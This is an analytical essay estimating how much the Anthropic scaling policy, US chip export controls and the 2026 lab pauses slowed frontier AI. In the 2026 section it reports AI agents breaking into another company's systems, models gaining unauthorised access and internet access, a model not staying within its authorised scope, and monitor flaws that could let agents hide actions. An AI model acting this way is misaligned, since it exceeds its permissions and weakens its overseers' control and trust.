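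Neither promise is likely to apply often. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence about all competitors will be rare. The definition of "highly capable" also leaves borderline cases unclear. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models, with an interval that includes values above and below double. In July, Anthropic also specified that a steady or slowing pace won't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

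Anthropic can still pause for other reasons. In November 2026 it delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, which Dario Amodei described as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The dispute over the lesson

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, so he is defending his own decision when he argues that it was right to drop the old promise. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

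Karnofsky's writing from 2023 supports him. METR's introduction to the policies that year suggested that developers keep the right to continue if others were racing ahead dangerously and every other way of preventing this had been exhausted. Developers who continued would have to tell their employees, their board and the authorities that their own work was no longer safe. *We're Not Ready*, an essay Karnofsky wrote that October, also presents the policies mainly as a route to consensus and regulation.

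But Anthropic promised more than Karnofsky had hoped for. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures. The exception was much narrower than the one METR had suggested, covering an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling itself a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which was a promise to stop if those safeguards weren't in place.

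#### Broken or empty

Anthropic's employees encouraged that understanding. Habryka says they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces an exchange from the policy's early days. Someone complained that it wasn't clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would eventually force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability had fallen to about zero.

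Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he thanks the company for admitting it in advance. Hubinger replies that he was describing the policy's limits and never said that they couldn't change. Habryka compares this to a website operator who promises never to pass on private messages, then amends the privacy policy and passes them on.

The texts support the charge that Anthropic broke one specific promise. In September 2023, it committed to writing the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. It added some detail in March 2025, but not the full set of measures it had promised, and it activated ASL-3 that May. In February 2026, it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

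Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it ever had to stop, using a power to revise the policy that it had always had. In a narrow sense, it broke nothing. But people value a promise to stop because it is supposed to hold when stopping requires sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one when it expected that to happen soon. Mowshowitz also points out that the 2024 exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without them, while version 3.0 allows it to be the first to do so.

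Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, says he never gave the RSP any credence and asks people to notice that he was right to call it empty. He was right about the promise to pause, but the policy did produce the classifiers and a struggle inside the company over what its thresholds required. It changed how Anthropic released its models, though no evidence shows that it affected the timing of those releases.

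Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its promise. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says abandoning it was right. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thinks that stopping because of the RSP would look as though the company had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

#### Whether the policies displaced something better

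Habryka's larger complaint is that the promises took talent away from other work. In 2023, he says, safety advocates had to choose between asking governments to slow AI directly and asking companies for conditional promises. Most of their talent, including the organisations that built the tests, went into the promises. No government adopted a real conditional pause, and the tests never became clear enough to trigger one. He would have preferred advocates to explain the danger of extinction to policymakers and press for measures that take effect immediately, such as liability for harm or limits on building data centres.

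Karnofsky replies that the same years are even stronger evidence against the "pause now" movement. He saw almost no political support for slowing AI directly, whereas testing for dangers and adding safeguards changed what companies did and influenced several laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for developers to publish frameworks much like the RSP.

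Karnofsky and Habryka are partly measuring different things. Karnofsky has the stronger evidence of better safety practice, but there is little evidence that either approach caused delay, since the laws that copied the RSP included its requirement to publish a framework but left out the halt. Karnofsky's comparison also ignores how much went into each effort. If, as Habryka says, most of the talent worked on company policies and tests, direct advocacy may have achieved less because it had fewer resources.

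However, Habryka's account of where the talent went is shaky. Karnofsky points out that work on tests for dangerous capabilities began before the policies and has other uses, and that most people in AI safety work on neither the tests nor the policies. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the effect, and guessed that the RSP accounted for 15 to 20% of the work at Anthropic. He also believes that nearly half of all safety talent works there. If both guesses are right, the RSP directed the work of about 8 to 10% of the field, not counting people at other companies and the testing organisations. Many of those people were engineers and researchers who were unlikely to have become lobbyists instead.

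The 2023 texts don't show that the policies had to compete with regulation. METR expected a company to advocate intensively for government action before using its escape clause, and *We're Not Ready* treated voluntary policies as a step towards law. But a conditional promise lets a politician or an executive agree now and postpone the hard part, and Habryka is right that the hard part never came.

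Karnofsky and Habryka disagree less about the best time to pause than it seems from their argument. Karnofsky thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the level of danger the original RSP implied, because researchers couldn't have studied more capable models. Habryka would have supported a pause in 2023 mainly because it would have made later ones easier. If he could choose, he would halt at about the capabilities he expects in early 2027. They differ over whether a promise made in advance could ever have caused such a halt, and the evidence so far is that it couldn't.

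### What the promises were worth in months

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Unless other developers or governments had followed its example, even a two-year pause would have delayed the frontier only for as long as Anthropic's lead lasted. The median lead since early 2024 has been about seven weeks, so keeping the promise would have gained roughly two months, and only if Anthropic had been ahead when it stopped. Unreleased models could make the true lead longer or shorter.

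Up to the end of 2025, the policies could have delayed the frontier mainly by occupying staff at the leading developers. Suppose that complying with them took 2% of the leader's technical work for the 24 months after OpenAI published its framework. If progress were proportional to staff time, this would have delayed the leader by about half a month. But perhaps half of the staff involved would have done other safety work anyway, and chips limit progress at least as much as staff do. Halving the estimate once for each of these reasons gives a delay of about four days.

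The 2% is a guess, and the true share could easily be half or double that. A leading developer may also have postponed a training run for a few weeks without saying so. A reasonable range for the delay is zero to one month, with a best guess of a few days. This estimate leaves out Habryka's criticism that the RSP made working at Anthropic respectable among people who feared AI. If their work sped up frontier development, the RSP's net delay would be smaller than estimated.

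## Chip export controls and the lead over China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the best chips for training AI models and the most advanced machines for making such chips. Developers could not change these rules, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own promise to pause. Of the efforts to slow AI between 2022 and 2025, the export controls had the clearest effect on what developers could build. But they restricted only developers in China, who were not at the frontier.

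### What the rules restricted

The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. These included Nvidia's A100 and its new H100. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017 and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits.

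Nvidia found a much quicker way, using the electrical fuses it builds into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the US government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap in the rules until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, though this includes some chips with little use in AI.

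| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | Barred chips above both limits, advanced chipmaking equipment, and work by US engineers in China's advanced chip factories |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | Barred the A800, the H800 and similar chips |
| December 2024 | Memory controls | Barred high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework | Extended the controls worldwide, with free access for 18 countries, caps for most others and a continued ban for China |
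| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Stopped sales of the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 limits |
| May 2025 | End of the Diffusion Framework | Removed the worldwide caps before they took effect |
| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Reopened sales of the H20 |
| December 2025 | Approval of the H200 | Opened the way to sales of a far stronger chip |

The Diffusion Framework was the most ambitious of these measures. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, it would also have controlled exports of closed frontier models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the framework two days before companies had to comply.

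The decision to allow H200 sales to China reversed much of the earlier policy. McGuire (2025) calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum the export limits allowed. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could produce in any single year until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia had been unable to sell China a chip with comparable processing power since the October 2023 ban on the H800.

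### Who wanted the controls

The official motive for the controls was national security. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says frontier AI will bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender to China. The 2022 rules cite China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Neither reason implies a wish to slow AI as a whole.

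Several people with ties to AI safety nevertheless helped shape the policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that attributes the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers, and Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in government offices. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.

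Critics disagree about how much these ties explain. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) claims the 2022 rules gave every indication of being "carefully directed" by CSET. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy partly to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI through its hardware, which people in AI alignment had popularised. It also traces the policy to a broader enthusiasm in Washington for technological "choke points".

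The second account fits the history better, because the foreign-policy side had already acted alone. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei, China's leading chip designer, from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It also kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. By 2022 both parties in Congress supported controls, and Republicans wanted stricter ones. The United States would very probably have restricted some chip technology without safety advocates, though they may have sped up the rules and focused them on AI chips.

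Their support for keeping the controls is easier to document. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative* (2025) records a $240,597 grant for research on better enforcement, made under Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that early in 2025 Anthropic also urged the new Trump administration to keep the controls.

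### Chips on each side

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 (the Commerce Department's figure) to 400,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of four to five million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also weaker. Engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the best one performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. McGuire multiplies chip numbers by performance and estimates that Huawei would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia if it made 400,000 chips, and about 5% as much if it made 800,000.

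The controls clearly contributed to this. Without the most advanced lithography machines, Chinese factories have to use slower methods that spoil more chips. Memory is another bottleneck. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. The memory shortage would have been worse if the US government had acted faster. News of the planned memory ban leaked in July 2024, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that the five months before it took effect let Chinese companies stockpile memory.

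Huawei's chips provide only part of the compute that Chinese developers use. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 (Chan, 2026). Nvidia supplied over 90% of that market before 2023. Chinese companies also own chips bought before the bans, and they can legally rent banned chips in data centres abroad.

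Some Chinese companies buy smuggled chips. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the H800 was still legal to sell to China and nearly as good as the H100. Large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. If the deals were all separate, they total at least $800 million. At a guessed price of $35,000 a chip, that would buy about 23,000 H100s, roughly a ninth of the number CSIS gives for xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. According to McGuire, TSMC also violated the rules by making nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

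These sums don't give a national total. The gap that commentators sometimes cite, between the 18% of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore and the 2% shipped there, doesn't give one either, because a company can legally bill a customer in one country and deliver in another.

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Qwen3-Max, which was released in September 2025. That is less than its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained three years earlier, and about a quarter of its estimate for GPT-5. Epoch labels the Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 estimates speculative.

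The controls can't explain all of this. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese counterparts, and McGuire thinks this is mainly because Chinese companies can't get the chips to fill them. But Chan adds that Chinese developers, especially the start-ups, have much less capital. Even with free trade in chips, some of them could not have afforded a cluster like xAI's.

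### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI calculates how many months Chinese models trail American ones on each day. It takes the best Chinese score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds how long ago the best American model was at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

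CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, uses a similar statistical method with its own choice of benchmarks, some of them unpublished. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only two months behind. The difference comes mainly from certain kinds of test. V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics set, against 100% for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

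CAISI is a US government agency and has an interest in finding that the US leads, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Developers can train their models for public tests, so an unpublished test is harder to game.

Test results for the newest Chinese models conflict in the same way. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by the company's own figures it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). In a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, it fell well short of the best models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

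| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models on the ECI | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, on CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, April 2026 | The same model, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, from any country | 4 months on average |

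The last row is not an estimate of China's position. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but OpenAI and Meta have also released open-weight models, and China's Qwen3-Max is closed. Some reported gaps also can't be converted into months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure of 2.7% between the top models, but even a small gap can take months to close if scores rise slowly.

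None of these gaps measures the effect of the controls, since Chinese developers might have lagged anyway. In Epoch's series, the gap was widest in May 2024, when Chinese developers could still use the H800s they had bought legally, and it was smaller after the rules had tightened. Chips remain useful for years, so a ban takes time to have an effect, and the narrowing doesn't show that the controls failed. GPT-4 also had a long lead over every other American developer's models, which export rules can't explain.

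### DeepSeek as the disputed case

DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund that owned 10,000 A100s before the controls began. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes failed experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of owning the chips. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI introduced its first ones.

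Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concludes that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Chinese engineers had to find more efficient methods, while American companies had less reason to economise because they could buy as much computing power as they liked. When China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the methods and the hardware.

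RAND and CSIS reply that the controls had hardly started to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal for a year because of a drafting error. If the 2022 rule had worked as intended, DeepSeek would have had to smuggle chips or use far weaker ones. RAND calculates that the H100 has 6.7 times the processing power of the H20.

They also consider DeepSeek's efficiency normal. RAND estimates that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months for 12 years. Epoch AI's data partly support this view. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and its March 2025 version scored 11 points higher. But Google, which had no shortage of chips, released Gemma 3 27B in the same month, and that model used a ninth of GPT-4's compute and scored 5 points higher than GPT-4. DeepSeek may have used compute somewhat more efficiently than Google, although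 the error ranges of the V3 and Gemma scores overlap slightly.

Brookings is right that the rules shaped what DeepSeek worked on. Several of its techniques suit chips with slow connections, the limitation the 2022 rule imposed. CSIS takes this as evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, believes the company also has at least 10,000 banned H100s.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has repeatedly complained about the controls. In July 2024 he said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blamed the chip bans instead. He has reason to want the controls removed, but DeepSeek also had to stop accepting new users when its app became popular, probably because it lacked computing capacity.

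CSIS goes further, claiming that without the controls China might already be ahead. Before 2022, Chinese companies were producing more AI patents than American companies and spending nearly as much on data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* likewise predicts that China would quickly overtake the United States if the controls were lifted.

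The record before the controls took hold makes it doubtful that they explain the lead over China up to 2025. Chinese companies could buy A100s freely until October 2022 and close substitutes for another year, yet it took them until May 2024 to pass a model that OpenAI had finished pre-training in August 2022. Something other than the chip rules was mostly responsible for that delay.

#### What would settle the dispute

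If a shortage of chips makes developers more efficient, Chinese developers should have improved their algorithms faster after 2022 than before, and faster than American developers did. If the controls mainly hold China back, Chinese algorithms should have kept improving at about the earlier rate, and the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as American companies install newer chips that China can't buy.

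The first comparison is hard to make because American developers publish so little. CSIS reports that US companies had independently found some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret, so China's apparent advantage may partly reflect DeepSeek's openness. The second comparison needs several years of data from after October 2023. The H200 decision offers another test. If Chinese developers receive these chips in large numbers, a shrinking gap would mean that the controls had been holding them back, while an unchanged gap would point to another cause.

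Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, complicates all of these tests. A Chinese developer that distills American models can keep up with less compute, whether or not its own methods have improved. Early DeepSeek models, when asked what they were, often answered that they were ChatGPT. Chan considers distillation serious but too limited to explain Chinese developers' progress by itself.

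### Why a delayed rival doesn't delay the frontier

Suppose the controls delay Chinese developers by *d* months, and that as a result they are *g* months behind the Americans. Without the controls, they would have been *g* − *d* months behind. If this number is above zero, an American company would have reached each new level first in any case, on the same date as it actually did. The controls delay the frontier directly only if the rival would otherwise have led:

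delay to the frontier = max(0, *d* − *g*)

If China is seven months behind the United States and export controls delayed it by four months, it would still have been behind without them, so the controls did not delay the frontier. If the controls delayed China by nine months, it would otherwise have led by two months, so they delayed the frontier by two months.

Otherwise, the benefit of a longer lead depends on how the leader uses it. American developers could have agreed to slow down together for about as long as China needed to catch up. They might have had slightly longer, since Chinese developers would have had no newer American models to distil. According to Fortune (2025), CSIS considers a lead of more than a year or two unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls, so a joint slowdown could have lasted roughly that long at most.

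Nobody used the lead over China to slow down before 2026. OpenAI was already holding back GPT-4 when the first controls began, and nothing it published links the delay to the controls. No American developer announced a slower schedule because China was behind. The frontier advanced faster from about April 2024, half a year after the United States tightened the controls.

Individual American companies had little opportunity to use the lead over China to slow down, because the leading company was typically only about seven weeks ahead of the next American one. Using the national lead for a pause would have required a law or an agreement among the American developers.

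Those who argued for chip export controls rarely proposed a slowdown. Transformer describes the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei set out in 2024, in which allied democracies would advance quickly while denying their rivals chips. They would use their lead to win and to set terms for others.

Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so CSIS concludes that each chip it didn't sell in China went to another customer, usually an American one. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison recalled a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to take more of their money. By leaving more chips for American developers, the controls probably made the frontier move slightly faster.

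### Whether the controls hardened the race

Transformer argues that the story of a race with China has damaged regulation and cooperation. Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Trump administration's 2025 action plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan undercut people in China who argue for safety rules.

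But the story of an AI race with China is older than the controls. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation in 2018. The US imposed the controls partly because it feared losing this race. A larger lead should also have weakened the case for hurrying, although R1 led many Americans to believe the lead was small.

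There is better evidence that the controls intensified the race in chips. Chan says they shocked the Chinese leadership into making a self-sufficient chip industry a priority. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Rhodium Group thinks American policymakers now accept this push as a drawback of the policy. The controls may therefore shorten America's lead later, perhaps when a pause would be more valuable.

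China's government doesn't seem to have responded to the controls by racing to build AGI. Transformer points out that the government's main AI plan is about spreading applications through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. It also notes that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI in 2026. The controls may well have made such talks harder to arrange, but they didn't rule them out.

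### Estimates for China and for the frontier

A change in the supply of chips can be converted into months with figures from Epoch AI that CSIS cites. Compute for training grows about 4.6 times a year, and better algorithms make each unit go about three times as far, for a combined factor of 13.8. If capability depends on the combination of the two, having *k* times as much compute moves a developer ahead by

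12 × ln(*k*) / ln(13.8) months

| Change in compute | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 6.3 months later |
| Half as much | 3.2 months later |
| 10% more | 0.4 months earlier |
| 20% more | 0.8 months earlier |

Liang has said that the chip restrictions force Chinese developers to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. This corresponds to a delay of three to six months. RAND's view that the H800 matched the H100 suggests a much smaller penalty for models trained on the H800. The penalty was larger for later models, because developers had to rely on H20s, Huawei's chips and any chips they could smuggle or rent. If the restrictions also pushed developers to become more efficient, the delay was shorter.

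By the end of 2025, export controls on chips had probably delayed the best Chinese models by about four months, with a plausible range from zero to nine. If safety advocates deserve a third of the credit, which is a guess, their share of the delay is a little over a month. Large sales of H200 chips to China could undo the whole delay.

The export controls had two small, opposite effects on the frontier. If they gave American developers 10% more chips, those developers reached each capability level about two weeks early. A gain of about one week is more realistic, because Nvidia kept using some of its production capacity to make the A800, H800 and H20 for China. There may also be a one-in-ten chance that Chinese developers would have taken the lead without the controls, by two months on average. In that case the controls delayed the frontier by two months, so the expected delay is six days,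 which nearly cancels the week gained from the extra chips.

The best estimate is therefore that the controls neither sped up nor delayed the frontier, with a range from one month earlier to one month later. Any cooperation the controls prevented would shift the estimate earlier. So would DeepSeek's published efficiency methods, if chip scarcity really led to them, because American developers could apply them to far more chips.

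## Whether the groundwork paid off in the pauses of 2026

By the end of 2025, the efforts to slow frontier AI had probably bought a few weeks. Their defenders can answer that the benefit came later. During those years safety advocates helped write rules for when a developer should stop, built tests for dangerous abilities and took jobs inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues had argued that the pace of AI depends on how worried people in the laboratories are. If so, this preparation should have mattered in 2026, when the models alarmed their own developers.

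### What stopped, and for how long

| Began in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | How long | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks | a breach by its own agents |
| Late July or August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | the same breach |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its next model, Astra, that fell short of new security rules | varied; Astra came out on 3 September | possible "Critical" hacking ability |
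| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | several weeks | unauthorised access by its own models |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | a research model reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | shelved | poor results in internal safety tests |
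| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | at least six weeks | no incident, according to Anthropic |

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its models had also gained unauthorised access during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. OpenAI hasn't published the hold's start date. If the hold began on 21 July, when the company disclosed the breach, it lasted almost five and a half weeks.

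Anthropic described its own stoppages on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is known from press reports. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's delay was the longest announced in advance. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January and may postpone it again. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow.

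### What set off each pause

Reporters gave different causes for OpenAI's August pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to the breach, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* linked it to Astra. OpenAI cited both in its announcement. The order of events suggests that the breach caused the two-week pause. The pause came directly after the breach, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of 6 August. Axios also reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

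That conclusion is the best evidence that the earlier work paid off. OpenAI was applying its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, under which a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

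At this level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

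OpenAI paused work before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. The clause covers a model that "reaches" the threshold, so the company could have continued for three more weeks while it gathered evidence. Only six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own requirement to pause when the evidence was ambiguous. In this case, a rule OpenAI had written in advance did interrupt work on a frontier model.

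But OpenAI had been tightening security since July because of the breach, so some of the Astra work would probably have stopped anyway. The framework was also poorly suited to the breach, because its clause on development applied to Critical models and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on a few kinds of work it considered most dangerous and hadn't covered all the training and testing in which models used tools.

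OpenAI then began rewriting the framework. Axios notes that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The changes OpenAI described in August added requirements, such as stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its rules in its own rewrite in February.

OpenAI paused in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It cited no capability threshold. OpenAI had teams of agents look for other ways out, fixed what they found and resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.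 METR had helped to design the scaling policies of 2023, so the earlier work was useful here too, although the review didn't cause the pause.

Anthropic had a longer history of promising to stop than OpenAI, so it should have stopped first if earlier promises had been decisive. But OpenAI, which had the more alarming breach, stopped sooner. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

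Anthropic's November delay is a better candidate for restraint that wasn't prompted by a scare. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that the delay didn't respond to any security incident or credible concern about one, and that it was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. But in September, Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that developers must slow the pace at which models improve, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

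Outsiders can't check the original date for this training run. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

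### The letter, the essays and the accord

The 2023 pause letter asked developers to stop training immediately, while the employees who signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition asked for the ability to slow development later. thezvi stresses this difference in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, so the petition had support from a leading developer that the earlier letter lacked.

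Some signatories held the fears that safety advocates had been spreading for years. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, for instance, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. But Axios traces the momentum to three announcements:

- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
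- On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated means of pausing and warned that AI might soon build its own successors.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the breach.

More than 1,200 employees signed in the summer of 2026. Warnings that had circulated for a decade may explain what the employees asked for once they were alarmed, but can't explain why they signed then and not before.

Earlier advocacy most clearly influenced the design of the proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for a law. Diario TI reports that he wants the law to let regulators block the training or use of models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, instead of limiting compute. This is the conditional pause of 2023, except that an agency would decide when it applies instead of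 the company.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce the requirement.

Amodei's September essay had also proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but withheld some access to protect their intellectual property.

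Governments did less. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Three weeks later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes terms on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, like the White House commitments of 2023, and these terms don't limit training. It was signed days after OpenAI's second pause, and its timing owes more to recent events than to the earlier efforts.

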